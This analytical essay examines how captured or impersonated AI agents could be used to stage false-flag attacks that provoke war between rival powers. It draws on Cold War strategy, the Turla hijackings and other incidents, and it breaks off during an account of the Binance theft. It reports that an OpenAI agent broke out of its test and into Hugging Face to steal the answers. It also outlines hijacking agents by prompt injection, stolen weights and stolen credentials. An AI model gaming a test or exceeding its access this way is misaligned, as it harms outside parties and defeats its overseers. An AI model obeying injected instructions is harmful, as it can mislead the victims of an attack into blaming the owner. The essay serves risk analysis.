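# Catalytic War and False-Flag Attacks Using Captured or Impersonated AI Agents

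## The three parties and the two ways of borrowing an agent

A catalytic war is a war between two parties that a third party deliberately sets off. The idea dates from the Cold War, when the main worry was that a small nuclear power might draw the United States and the Soviet Union into fighting each other. AI agents, which are AI models given the tools, instructions and permissions to act for somebody, may offer a new way to start such a war. A third party could attack one power with an agent that belongs to another, or appears to, so that the victim blames the other power.

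In an invented case, two nuclear-armed powers are quarrelling over a strait. One of them runs several thousand AI agents that search its own government networks for security holes. The intelligence service of a third country takes control of a handful of these agents and uses them to attack the rival's electricity grid. On a January night, the rival's capital loses power. Within hours, its investigators correctly trace the intrusion to the other power's agents, which were running on that power's own machines. The rival's cabinet starts preparing a strike. The government that owns the agents insists that it did not order the attack. This is true, but it would say the same if it had ordered it.

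### Instigator, owner and victim

The third country in this story is the instigator, which stages the attack and wants someone else blamed. The power whose capital was blacked out is the victim, which must decide whether to retaliate and against whom. The owner is the party whose agent the instigator captured or imitated. Any of the three might be something other than a state. An instigator could be a terrorist group, and an owner could be a company, in which case the victim may well hold the company's government responsible.

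The word "catalytic" comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction but is not changed by it. An essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, explains that the third party would likewise remain unscathed by the process it had started. The Nautilus Institute's *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* uses the term in the same way, for a malevolent third party that tries to induce nuclear war between two other nuclear states. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) defines the term differently and doesn't require a deceiver. It calls a nuclear war catalytic when a state resorts to nuclear weapons because non-nuclear weapons threaten its existence, or that of an ally it has firmly promised to defend.

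*'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) acknowledges that many people considered the Cold War concept of catalytic war unworkable, but argues that digital technology has made it more plausible. The Modern War Institute essay summarising that article is mostly about faked videos, floods of false information and interference with warning systems. Little has been written about the different method of capturing somebody's agent and attacking with it.

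In a false-flag attack, the attacker makes the attack look like someone else's work. In the best-known cases, a government staged one to justify a war it wanted to fight itself. In 1939, German operatives faked a Polish attack at Gleiwitz, and Germany then invaded Poland. The instigator of a catalytic war instead wants two other parties to fight each other. *Outer Space Cyberattacks* (2024), a collection of scenarios, gives a simple three-party example. State C wants to spoil the cooperation between states A and B, so it spies on A's sensitive data and fakes its network address and other clues to implicate B. C's goal is to ruin a space project, but the book adds that such an operation could lead to war. In a variant from the Modern War Institute, a non-state group deceives both states at once, and each believes that the other is attacking.

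The word "owner" can mislead here, because the firm that makes a model is often not the party that runs an agent on it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, a coding agent from the American company Anthropic, for an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. Since the operator apparently was not American, a victim who identified only the model would have attributed the campaign to the wrong country.

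### What an agent consists of

In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots on the grounds that agents take actions to pursue a goal, based on decisions the model makes while it is running. Several separable parts make this possible.

The weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The instructions set out the agent's role and limits, usually in a standing text called the system prompt. Tools are the programs the agent can call, such as a web browser, a command line or (in the invented case) a scanner that probes networks for weaknesses. Credentials are the keys, passwords and certificates the agent uses to prove whom it acts for. Delegated authority is what the person or organisation behind those credentials has allowed the agent to do on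 its behalf, ideally set out in a signed record that can be traced to somebody with legal standing.

An attacker need not take all of this. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that an outsider can insert new instructions into the system prompt, steal the credentials or abuse the tools without changing the underlying model. Credentials look like the easiest part to steal. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes safer credentials, describes the ones agents get today as exportable "bearer secrets" with broad permissions. Anyone who holds a bearer secret can use it.

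A copy is one running instance of an agent. Outsiders have trouble telling whose agent they have met because an agent can have many copies. Otsuka and colleagues treat two deployments of the same weights as having the same identity at the level of the model. The same configuration of prompt and tools may also run as thousands of instances at once. The owner can tell these instances apart internally by giving each running process a short-lived certificate, but the certificate proves only that a trusted process is running and does not guarantee what the process will do next.

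The victim has less evidence. It sees network traffic, commands and source addresses, which can be the same whether the instigator or the owner controls the copy. Behaviour doesn't reliably identify a copy either, since the same weights can give different outputs for the same input. Poor security practice makes identification harder still. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. Others let agents use a human employee's login, and South warns that agents often act in ways that nobody can distinguish from their users. A log entry may therefore not show whether a person or an agent acted, let alone which agent.

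### Capture and impersonation

Capture means gaining control of a genuine copy of the agent, its weights or its credentials. Impersonation means making another system's actions look like those of the owner's agent without holding any part of it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) draws a related distinction between attackers who deploy agents themselves and attackers who hijack agents that others operate. An impersonator belongs to the first group, but also disguises its agent as someone else's.

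If the owner's agents run on a commercial model that anyone can rent, an instigator can rent the same model, write a similar system prompt and attack in the owner's usual style. This is impersonation rather than capture, even though the model is the real one, because the instigator has not taken control of the owner's agents. Lohn (2025) argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that if Russian and Chinese operators both have the same AI write their attack scripts, the scripts are weaker evidence of which of them was responsible. Lohn adds that an attacker could tell an AI to imitate another group in order to stage a false flag.

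Impersonation and capture leave the owner with different defences. If an attacker impersonates the agent, the owner's records contain nothing about the attack, so it can truthfully say that the agent was not its own, though it will struggle to prove this. If the attacker instead captures a running copy, the owner's logs may contain the whole operation (other kinds of capture leave different traces). The owner can then say only that it never gave the order. This defence is weaker, and a government that uses it must admit during a crisis that it lost control of its own system.

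### Deterrence, second strikes and attribution

Deterrence by retaliation means discouraging an attack by threatening a response too destructive for the attacker to accept. A government that cannot tell who attacked it cannot promise to punish the right party, and an instigator who expects someone else to be blamed has little to fear from the threat. A false-flag attack therefore gets around deterrence and exploits the victim's readiness to retaliate, which deterrence depends on.

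A second-strike force is one that can survive an attack and still retaliate. The University of Illinois' *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions* gives the standard definition of mutual assured destruction, in which both sides have enough protected weapons to destroy each other even after being hit first. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war", and he counted mischief by third parties among the things that might prompt a bad decision. Second-strike forces matter to catalytic war because a country whose retaliatory weapons are safe from surprise attack has time to check what happened. Its adversary knows this and so has less reason to panic. Where striking first brings a large advantage, a false alarm puts the victim under heavy pressure to act before it has established the facts.

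Attribution means finding out who is responsible for an attack and judging how sure one can be. With AI agents, it involves at least three questions: which model was running, whose agent it was, and who gave the order. The investigators in the invented case correctly identified the model and the agent's owner, but they were wrong about who gave the order, which is what matters for war.

In an incident in July 2026, these questions had to be answered separately even though nobody was trying to deceive. An OpenAI agent undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and said that it did not yet know which language model was behind it. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agent was its own, according to the timeline in Willison (2026),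 *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. The evidence was split between the two companies, which resolved the problem by talking to each other. Chocron and colleagues describe this split as the general problem: the victim sees the harmful actions but not the account behind them, while the company hosting the model has the account in its logs but cannot see what the agent did outside.

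Two rival states would find that harder. A government that runs a model on its own machines has no outside vendor, so only the suspect has the evidence from inside the system. In the July incident, nobody had told the agent to attack Hugging Face. The computer scientist Alan Woodward, interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated to do the task it was set. A victim therefore has to consider three explanations that can look the same from outside: the owner ordered the attack, a third party took over the agent, or the agent attacked without anyone intending it.

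### Five links

For the instigator's plan to end in war, five things have to happen in order:

1. The instigator obtains the owner's agent or fakes it convincingly.
2. The attack succeeds and does enough harm to matter.
3. The victim blames the owner.
4. The victim retaliates against the owner.
5. The owner answers with force.

If any step in the chain fails, there is no war, though there may be great damage. For example, the victim may blame the owner but judge the harm too small for a military response, or the owner may absorb a mistaken strike and ask for talks.

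If each of the five links in this chain has a 50% chance of holding, and the links are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The 50% figures are placeholders because nobody has measured these probabilities, but the arithmetic shows why elaborate plots tend to look unlikely on paper.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can also mislead badly. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave each of them 50%, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. The NECSI's *A Lesson in the Errors of Statistical Thinking* objects that the calculation assumes independence, which is generally not valid. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. The probability of each later stage should assume that all the earlier ones have happened, and people rarely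 adjust their estimates far enough when they try to imagine this. They also forget that there may be several routes to the same stage, as there are here, where an attack can start with either capture or impersonation. Jeff Kaufman, whose own estimate Yudkowsky had used as a bad example, replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he would want to see more cases before calling the method a fallacy. The two positions are compatible, because multiplying is valid if each probability is properly conditioned on the earlier stages and covers every route to its stage.

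In a crisis, the numbers for the last three links should probably be higher, and they rise together. Leaders who expect the worst of an adversary are less likely to insist on careful attribution, according to the Modern War Institute. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND study of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, includes the same dependence in its model of false missile warnings. During a crisis, minor alarms that operators would normally have time to dismiss can remain unresolved when leaders must decide whether to launch, and leaders are also more willing to launch.

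Made-up figures can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose relations are calm half the time and in crisis the other half. In calm periods, blame, retaliation and the owner's answer each have a 10% chance, given that the earlier links have held. In a crisis, each has a 90% chance. The average is still 50% per link. If the first two links keep their even chance, the probability of the whole chain is about 9%, three times the earlier result. An instigator would also choose its moment, and if it waits for a crisis, the probability is 18%.

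Dependence on the victim's reaction can also work against the instigator. A victim with a secure second-strike force may take time to examine the evidence, even in a crisis, and could become suspicious if the blame seems too convenient.

No catalytic nuclear war has ever occurred, but the steps that could lead to one can still be studied. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman illustrates this with the Concorde crash of July 2000, in which a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the aircraft came down. No Concorde had crashed before, but the fleet's tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a tank, so the first half of the chain was on record long before the crash. For steps that have never happened, Hellman suggests using evidence from related events, including war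 games that ended badly. Similarly, for a staged attack, security tests and real break-ins provide evidence about the theft and use of agents, but there is little evidence about the decisions to retaliate beyond past and simulated crises.

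## The Cold War fear of a war started by a third party

In the late 1950s only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, but many people expected other countries to get them soon. The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that a dozen or more states could build a bomb in perhaps six years. Strategists called the spread of the bomb to more states the Nth-country problem. Catalytic war was part of this problem because a new nuclear power might want the Americans and the Soviets to fight.

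Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) gave the public a version of the idea. In Schelling's 1960 retelling of the plot, a bomb of unknown origin goes off, the Americans and British make a show of force at Cairo, Egypt bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. A character explains that somebody had to decide within minutes, and that people in Canberra now think he decided wrongly. China then takes the opportunity to destroy Russia. Schelling suspected that the story was too easy, because it combined false alarms, misunderstandings and new nuclear powers with two large countries that were planning a war anyway. Shute also gives no sign that Egypt meant to frame Russia, so the war results from mistaken identity and is not quite catalytic.

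### Kahn's anonymous submarine

In *Some Problems in the Near Future* (1962), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, listed ten dangers of a world in which many states have nuclear weapons. The tenth was "catalytic and anonymous war". Kahn argued that many nations would be able to worsen a crisis or start a war between two other powers for their own purposes, and that some would feel pressure to do so.

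Kahn's main example is a nation that finds two of its cities destroyed by missiles from submarines like the American Polaris boats, which had entered service in 1960. Presumably it could not tell which of several nations had fired. He adds that an obvious suspect might make an attack safer for a third power, because the victim would look at the suspect first. He also mentions suitcase bombs, which private groups might use to provoke a war between two nations.

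Kahn covers all this in one paragraph. He asks how the nation that lost two cities should react but doesn't answer. He says one would have to construct many scenarios to get a feeling for the possibilities, and leaves that work to others. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published another treatment the same year, Kobe's eighteen-page article *A theory of catalytic war* (1962).

The ninth danger on Kahn's list, which is less well known, is that a large power could use a small power's nuclear weapons as an excuse to attack it. Without nuclear weapons, the small power can hardly look dangerous enough to justify an attack. Once it has them, the large power could "arrange for, or... counterfeit" the firing of one of the small power's missiles, and then disarm it by force with other countries' approval. The instigator and the supposed victim are the same state, as at Gleiwitz in 1939. Arranging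 a real launch corresponds closely to capturing an AI agent, and counterfeiting a launch to impersonating one.

Two years earlier, in *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn had partly answered the question of who would take such a risk. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection of extracts, reprints a passage about future powers that are rich and technically able yet "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". Wohlstetter adds that Kahn was thinking of China, which turned out to be more careful, and that Iran, Pakistan and North Korea fit the description better. But the passage is about reckless states in general, and a reckless state may have nothing to gain from a war between two others.

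### Why strategists doubted it

Most analysts of the period mentioned catalytic war as an afterthought, if at all, and worried much more about a deliberate attack or a small war that escalated. They had several reasons, some of which hold up better today than others.

One objection to the idea of catalytic war was that a missile can be traced to its source. Radar can track a warhead's path back towards the launch site, and since the 1970s infrared satellites have been able to detect the launch itself. This is a good objection for missiles fired from land. It is weaker for missiles fired from submarines, because the launch point doesn't show who owns the submarine, although only the United States and the Soviet Union had missile submarines in 1962 and only a handful of states have them now. A bomb hidden in a suitcase or a ship's hold leaves no path to trace. Laboratories can learn a good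 deal from the radioactive debris, but that takes days or longer.

An attack by a captured AI agent would reverse this objection. A missile's trail tends to clear an innocent suspect because it leads elsewhere, but the trail of a network intrusion by a captured agent may lead straight to the suspect's own computers.

Another reason for doubt was that few parties had the bomb. Kahn expected this to change. He thought the price of a nuclear weapon might fall to about $100,000, which a fanatical member of the middle class could save up. But in the 22 years after Britain's first test in 1952, only France, China and India tested a nuclear device for the first time. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and no private group is known to have one. Kahn was therefore wrong to expect many possible instigators, the point that mattered most to his argument.

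This objection holds only if the instigator needs its own nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), an Arms Control Today review of political scientist James Johnson's 2023 book *AI and the Bomb*, argues that the slow spread of nuclear weapons has kept most nuclear rivalries between pairs of states, where mutual threats are more or less comprehensible. It reasons that a state or group that could use AI to provoke one of those states would not need its own arsenal, so the number of nuclear powers would no longer limit the number of instigators.

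The instigator also risked being discovered and destroyed by one or both superpowers. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values the war it wants at 1 and counts its own destruction as a loss of 100. If the plot has a 3% chance of working, roughly the odds of five steps all succeeding when each has an even chance, the expected gain is 0.03. The plot is then worth trying only if the chance of being found out and destroyed is below 0.03%, and hardly any government could be that confident.

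If discovery would bring only sanctions, counted as a penalty of 1, the same plot is worth trying with a chance of discovery of up to 3%. A hacking operation that fails early might well bring no worse a penalty, but nobody could expect one that light after destroying two cities. Some instigators, such as a regime about to fall or a group with no territory to strike, would accept even the worst penalty.

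Unlike a chemical catalyst, the instigator would probably be harmed by a nuclear war between superpowers. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, point out that a large enough exchange could leave even distant countries short of food, because smoke from burning cities would cool the climate. A state that understood this would have little reason to want such a war, but it might still want a conventional war between its rivals, or just a crisis that ruined their relations. Those are easier to bring about, but they could escalate further than the instigator wanted.

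Finally, the plot needs a victim that strikes before it has worked out what happened. In the extracts that Wohlstetter collected, Kahn warned that if each side could destroy the other's forces in a first strike, even a minor crisis or accident might set off a war, because each would fear that the other was about to attack. A third party would then only need to cause a minor crisis. Submarines made Kahn's anonymous attack possible, but as the superpowers put more of their missiles in submarines and hardened silos, the victim of such an attack had more time to investigate before striking.

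### Drawing in a patron and baiting a rival

Political scientists also use "catalytic" in a different sense. In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), Vipin Narang uses it to name one of several nuclear postures that regional powers adopt. A weak state keeps a small arsenal, usually without admitting it. When it is in serious danger, it threatens to reveal or use the weapons so that a powerful patron (in practice, the United States) will step in to help.

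South Africa is the clearest case. It built six bombs, and its three-stage plan was to neither confirm nor deny that it had them, then to tell Western governments in private if the country came under threat, and then to test or display a weapon openly. It never got past the first stage. The government dismantled the weapons, and President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in 1993. Narang also puts Israel in this category for much of the Cold War. By some accounts, Israel readied its nuclear missiles during the war of October 1973 in a way that Washington would notice, shortly before a large American airlift of arms. Historians still dispute whether Israel sent such a signal and whether it made any difference.

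In both senses of "catalytic," a third party's actions bring a great power into a conflict. The instigator of a catalytic war needs to stay hidden, whereas South Africa's threat could have worked only if Washington knew who was making it. The weak state in Narang's account also wants its patron to end the danger, preferably without a fight, and a war between the great powers could be a disaster for it.

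A small nuclear power could also draw larger ones into a conflict without a false flag if alliances already connect them to its quarrel. Open Nuclear Network (2026) puts the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 1.3%. That figure covers an exchange with any cause, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of catalytic war. North Korean provocations are one possible route to a confrontation, because they could pull in both countries through their alliance commitments.

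"Bait and bleed" resembles catalytic war in motive. John Mearsheimer used the phrase in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) for a state that provokes its rivals into a long war with each other while it stays out and keeps its strength. His example is Catherine the Great, who told her secretary in 1791 that she was racking her brains for a way to push Austria and Prussia into French affairs, because she had unfinished business and wanted them out of her way. Both were at war with France the following year, largely for reasons of their own, and in 1793 Russia and Prussia took large parts of Poland. Catherine relied on diplomacy rather than a faked attack. The strategy also assumes that the war will exhaust the rivals slowly and spare the state that provoked it, which is a poor assumption about a nuclear war.

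### Two hoaxes

Baum and colleagues collected 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. They declined to rate how close each came because experts disagree. Some think that many came very close, while another thinks that none has since 1945. The two incidents that most resemble a catalytic plot both involved Pakistan, and in both the deception was a false message.

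The first took place during the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, in which gunmen from a Pakistani militant group killed more than 160 people. On 28 November, while the fighting continued, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned President Asif Ali Zardari and threatened military action. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* reported the following week that Pakistan had put its air force on high alert for about a day. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, contacted Mukherjee, who denied making the call. Pakistan's information minister insisted that the caller's number belonged to the Indian foreign ministry.

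A year later *Dawn* reported that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant imprisoned in Pakistan for his part in the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl, and that he had used a mobile phone from his cell. If that is right, a prisoner's phone call led a nuclear-armed state to prepare for war. But the story relies heavily on the Pakistani press and unnamed officials, and the two governments never agreed on where the call came from.

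The second was in December 2016, when a website called AWD News published a story in which Israel threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The Modern War Institute essay recounts that Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, believed the story and warned Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The Israeli defence ministry replied that the report was fictitious. A quick check would have raised doubts, since the story attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the ministry in May. There is no good evidence that whoever wrote the story wanted a war or expected a minister to read it.

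The 2008 call had a much greater effect than the 2016 story. Pakistan and Israel were not in a crisis in 2016, and the story led only to an embarrassing tweet. The 2008 call came during a real attack that gave India good reason to be angry, so Pakistan's leaders might have expected a threat from Mukherjee. In both cases, the supposed aggressor could deny the message, and the denial was easy to believe because no aircraft had crossed a border and no missile had moved.

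### Johnson's revival of the idea

Johnson opens his Modern War Institute essay with the 2016 story. Analysts had dismissed catalytic nuclear war partly because terrorists were unlikely to acquire a nuclear weapon. In his 2021 journal article, Johnson argues that terrorists may not need one, because provoking a nuclear-armed state by digital means is becoming a more accessible option than acquiring a bomb or even making a "dirty bomb" that scatters radioactive material.

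He illustrates this with three fictional scenarios. In the first, a non-state group deceives two rival states at once, perhaps by manipulating data, flooding social media or faking the source of a message. One of the states then launches a pre-emptive attack, which the other sees as unprovoked aggression.

In the second scenario, relations between two states are already tense. A third party floods social media and open-source intelligence sites with false satellite images and location data, which seem to show one state moving its mobile nuclear missile launchers. The other state can't tell whether the information is true. Its military commanders press for a response, and that state strikes first.

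The third uses a deepfake, a fabricated video that looks real. A state hires hackers to make a video of a rival's senior commanders planning a surprise attack on another country, and to leak it into that country's AI-assisted intelligence system. The country strikes the rival, which escalates quickly because it fears losing its leadership and its chance to act.

Johnson calls the deception in the first scenario a "double-sided catalytic attack". In an ordinary false flag, the accused state knows that it did nothing, so it can stay calm, offer evidence and ask for time. If the instigator deceives both sides, each sees itself as the victim and takes the other's denial for a lie. But the instigator then has to carry out two deceptions, and either could expose it. If the two governments shared information, they might also notice that both had been attacked and that neither had ordered an attack.

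In the Modern War Institute essay, Johnson gives several reasons for thinking that the threshold for such operations has fallen. Convincing fakes are getting cheaper and easier to make. Cyberattacks are hard to trace. Nuclear and conventional forces increasingly share satellites, radars and communication networks, so a government may mistake interference with one for an attack on the other. Leaders also have less time to decide.

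He considers psychology as important as technology. People who have too much information and unfamiliar equipment tend to rely on fast, intuitive judgement. They may also trust a computer's output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Research on fake images suggests that people's existing beliefs affect whether they accept a fake more than their gullibility does. This would help an instigator who accuses a country's worst enemy, since the audience is already inclined to believe the accusation.

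Johnson's examples show that someone can produce and spread a frightening false story with few resources, but they are weaker evidence that such a story could lead to nuclear war. He cites a false alert about a chemical plant explosion that residents of a Louisiana parish received by text message in 2014, and a fake video from 2017 in which an American B-52 seemed to have dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. Neither led a government to take military action, and a nuclear strike would be a far greater escalation than an angry tweet or an air force alert. Johnson accepts that his second scenario could end peacefully if one side's software exposed the fake, or if the accused state gave reassurances through private channels. He also thinks that less sophisticated groups probably could not attack early-warning satellites and radars, although he expects AI to make such attacks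 easier.

All three scenarios depend on false information. The launchers in the second have not moved, and the commanders in the third never planned an attack, so a government with time to check could find out that the threat did not exist. The deceived state also has to strike before it has been harmed, based on a prediction. An instigator with a captured agent would need less from its victim. The damage would be real and the agent would really belong to its owner, so the victim would only have to draw the natural conclusion that the owner was responsible. Johnson's points about haste, mistrust and overloaded leaders would still apply to the victim's decision whether to retaliate, but the instigator would first have to get control of the agent and do serious harm with it.

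## Attacking through a captured agent

An instigator can capture an agent by stealing its weights, hijacking a running copy, or stealing its credentials. These methods differ in how strongly the evidence they leave implicates the owner and in how long the instigator can keep using what it took.

### Weights, running copies and credentials

An instigator who steals a model's weights can run the model on its own machines for as long as it likes. It can write new instructions, train away the model's refusals to do harm, and run as many copies as its hardware allows. The owner's records may show the theft, because the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes and the thief has to copy them out, but they will not show what the instigator does with the model afterward, including the attack.

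Stolen weights alone, though, are of little use for a false flag. The instigator runs the model on its own machines, without the owner's network addresses or keys, so the victim would have to recognise the model from its behaviour, which is hard. Even then, the model is strong evidence against its owner only if it is secret and the victim knows that only one government has ever had it. Stealing a model that anyone can rent or download would not help the instigator frame the owner.

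Hijacking a running copy gives the instigator less freedom but incriminates the owner far more. The copy stays on the owner's machines and keeps its tools, credentials and place in the network, but its task changes. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its owner. An instigator already inside the owner's network might instead rewrite the agent's standing instructions.

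The victim would then trace the attack to the owner's machines, as in the invented blackout. The owner's logs might contain the text that diverted the agent, but if the instigator had time to delete it, the logs may record only the attack and no visible reason for it. The capture ends when the owner notices it or when the task finishes and the process shuts down, although a planted instruction may survive longer in an agent that keeps a memory between tasks.

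With stolen credentials, the instigator can act under the agent's name without touching the model. Systems that accept the key record the visitor as the agent. The owner's records would show that the key was used while the agent was idle or doing something else, which is good evidence of innocence if the logs are complete and the victim believes them. Credentials are also easy to cancel. A certificate may expire after an hour, but a permanent key works until the owner learns that someone else has it and revokes it. The thief may be an insider. Lohn points out that insiders can do a lot of damage with little technical skill because they already have access.

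| Kind of capture | What the instigator gains | What points to the owner | What the owner's records show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A private copy of the model, with no limits on its use | Little, unless only the owner is known to have the model | Perhaps the theft, but nothing of the attack | Permanently |
| Hijacked running copy | The owner's machines, tools and permissions | Almost everything | The whole attack, and perhaps the planted instructions | Until the task ends or the owner notices |
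| Stolen credentials | The agent's access to other systems | The agent's name in those systems' logs | Use of the key with no matching activity by the agent | Until they expire or the owner revokes them |

An instigator with both the model's weights and the credentials could run its own copy of the model and sign in as the owner's agent.

The table is inferred from how agents work, and it can't be checked against a real case because there is no known staged attack through a captured AI agent. In the closest precedent, human hackers took over other hackers' operations.

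### Russian hackers inside an Iranian operation

Turla is a hacking group that the US government attributes to the FSB, Russia's security service. In October 2019 the NSA (2019), the American signals intelligence agency, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) revealed in a joint advisory that Turla had been working through the tools and servers of Iranian hackers. The British edition is titled *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019). An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is the security industry's term for a skilled and patient hacking group, usually one that works for a state. *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says the security firm Symantec identified the Iranian group as APT34, also called OilRig.

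The investigation began with Neuron and Nautilus, two implants, which are programs that hackers leave on a victim's computer to receive their commands. The NCSC had warned about them in late 2017 and early 2018, after finding them in use alongside Snake, Turla's own toolkit. Investigators then found more victims, some with no trace of Snake on their computers. In some cases, someone using an internet address linked to Iranian hackers seemed to have installed the implant, and Turla's machines had connected to it only later. The two agencies concluded that the implants were very likely Iranian and that Turla had taken them over.

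Turla's methods paralleled each way of capturing an agent. It stole the code needed to build its own versions of Neuron and run them without the Iranians' servers, much as a thief could run stolen weights. It also used the control panels of Poison Frog, an Iranian tool, to order computers the Iranians had already infected to download more software, which resembles hijacking a copy in place. And it held the cryptographic keys needed to command the implants, the equivalent of an agent's credentials. Turla got much of this by infecting the Iranians' own operational computers and copying files, passwords, lists of current victims and records of the operators' keystrokes.

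Turla did not know where all the Iranian implants were, so it scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses in at least 35 countries for one type of Iranian backdoor. Investigators recovered a log of the results from a computer that Turla had hacked. In the advisory, the figure of 35 countries refers to this scanning, although SC Media's *Russian Turla group masqueraded as Iranian hackers* reported that the group had infiltrated organisations in more than 35 countries.

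The NSA and the NCSC judged that the people behind the Iranian tools were "almost certainly not aware" of what Turla was doing with them. If a victim had accused Iran then, Iranian officials could have denied it but would have had no evidence to offer. According to Computer Weekly, the joint investigation took two years, and until then Turla's attacks had seemed to come from Iran. A defender who found Neuron after an Iranian break-in might also have wrongly blamed Russia, because the NCSC's first warnings tied the tool to Turla.

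### A Pakistani group's servers

From late 2022 Turla did much the same to an espionage group based in Pakistan, which Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) calls Storm-0156. Microsoft investigated with Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American network operator Lumen, and they published their findings in December 2024. Over two years, Turla got into 33 of the servers the group used to control infected computers. It used some of them to install its own software in Afghan government networks, including those of the foreign ministry and the intelligence service. In April 2023 it also got into the Pakistani operators' own workstations.

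The discovery started with what Danny Adamitis of Black Lotus Labs calls a routine investigation into an attack on a power company. In his conference talk *Sheep Dipped*, Adamitis (2025) recounts how the trail led from that company to the Pakistani group's whole network, and from there to Turla. Black Lotus Labs had found 11 of the group's servers, all communicating with the same three unfamiliar machines, which were rented from a provider the group had not used before. Microsoft recognised the three machines as Turla's. The evidence about the workstations was similar. On 4 May 2023, someone using an IP address in Pakistan was operating one of the group's servers, and for almost two hours of the same session that address was also connected to a Turla machine.

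Turla exposed itself because it had to keep communicating with the systems it had captured. Lumen, which runs a large part of the internet's backbone, could watch that traffic, but the Pakistani hackers and their victims could not. A hijacked AI agent might not need continued contact. If one planted instruction is enough to set its goal, the agent can work out the remaining steps itself. Without further contact, however, the instigator could not correct the agent if something went wrong.

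Black Lotus Labs thinks state hackers are especially easy to capture. State hackers avoid modern security software because it has exposed their secret tools in the past, and they routinely delete their logs. A government that uses AI agents to hack might keep the same habits. It would then be less likely to notice a hijacking, and after an attack it would have little evidence that someone else had been in control.

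Turla wanted to spy and to stay hidden. Microsoft found that Turla had used the tools or servers of at least six other groups in seven years, and assessed that it did so "exclusively" for espionage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage* lists two more cases from 2022, one involving malware called Andromeda and the other a group based in Kazakhstan. Borrowing from other groups helped Turla hide because a victim who investigated would blame the other group. Microsoft also noticed that Turla loaded its software through the same legitimate Windows program as the Pakistani hackers and used similar file names, possibly to pass for them. Nothing in either investigation suggests that Turla wanted its victims to retaliate against Iran or Pakistan.

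Even so, the Pakistani case came close to the opening of a catalytic plot. A Russian intelligence service controlled servers belonging to hackers in Pakistan who regularly targeted the government and electricity industry of India, another nuclear-armed state. It could have tried to damage something in India and leave a trail leading to Pakistan. But Turla was cautious in India. Microsoft saw it use a Pakistani implant to install its own software on only one desktop computer there, and Black Lotus Labs saw no such installations. Microsoft suggests that Russian politics or the division of work within the FSB could explain the restraint, or that Microsoft itself may have missed some of the activity. To cause damage, Turla would also have needed to do much more than copy documents, and few intrusions give a hacker a way to turn off the power.

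Borrowed access has drawbacks, too. As Microsoft notes, it reaches only the targets that interested the first group, and if that group is careless, it can set off an alarm that exposes both. An instigator would have the same problems with a hijacked agent. The instigator could attack only what the agent can reach, using only the tools the owner has supplied, and the owner's other mistakes might draw attention at the wrong moment.

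### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers used a company's AI tool against it while stealing about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the company's account. In September the hackers infected an engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer to get into an internal AI tool, which helped them take over the computers of two colleagues who worked on the company's cryptocurrency wallets. Nine days later they started the theft through one colleague's computer, using credentials stolen from the other.

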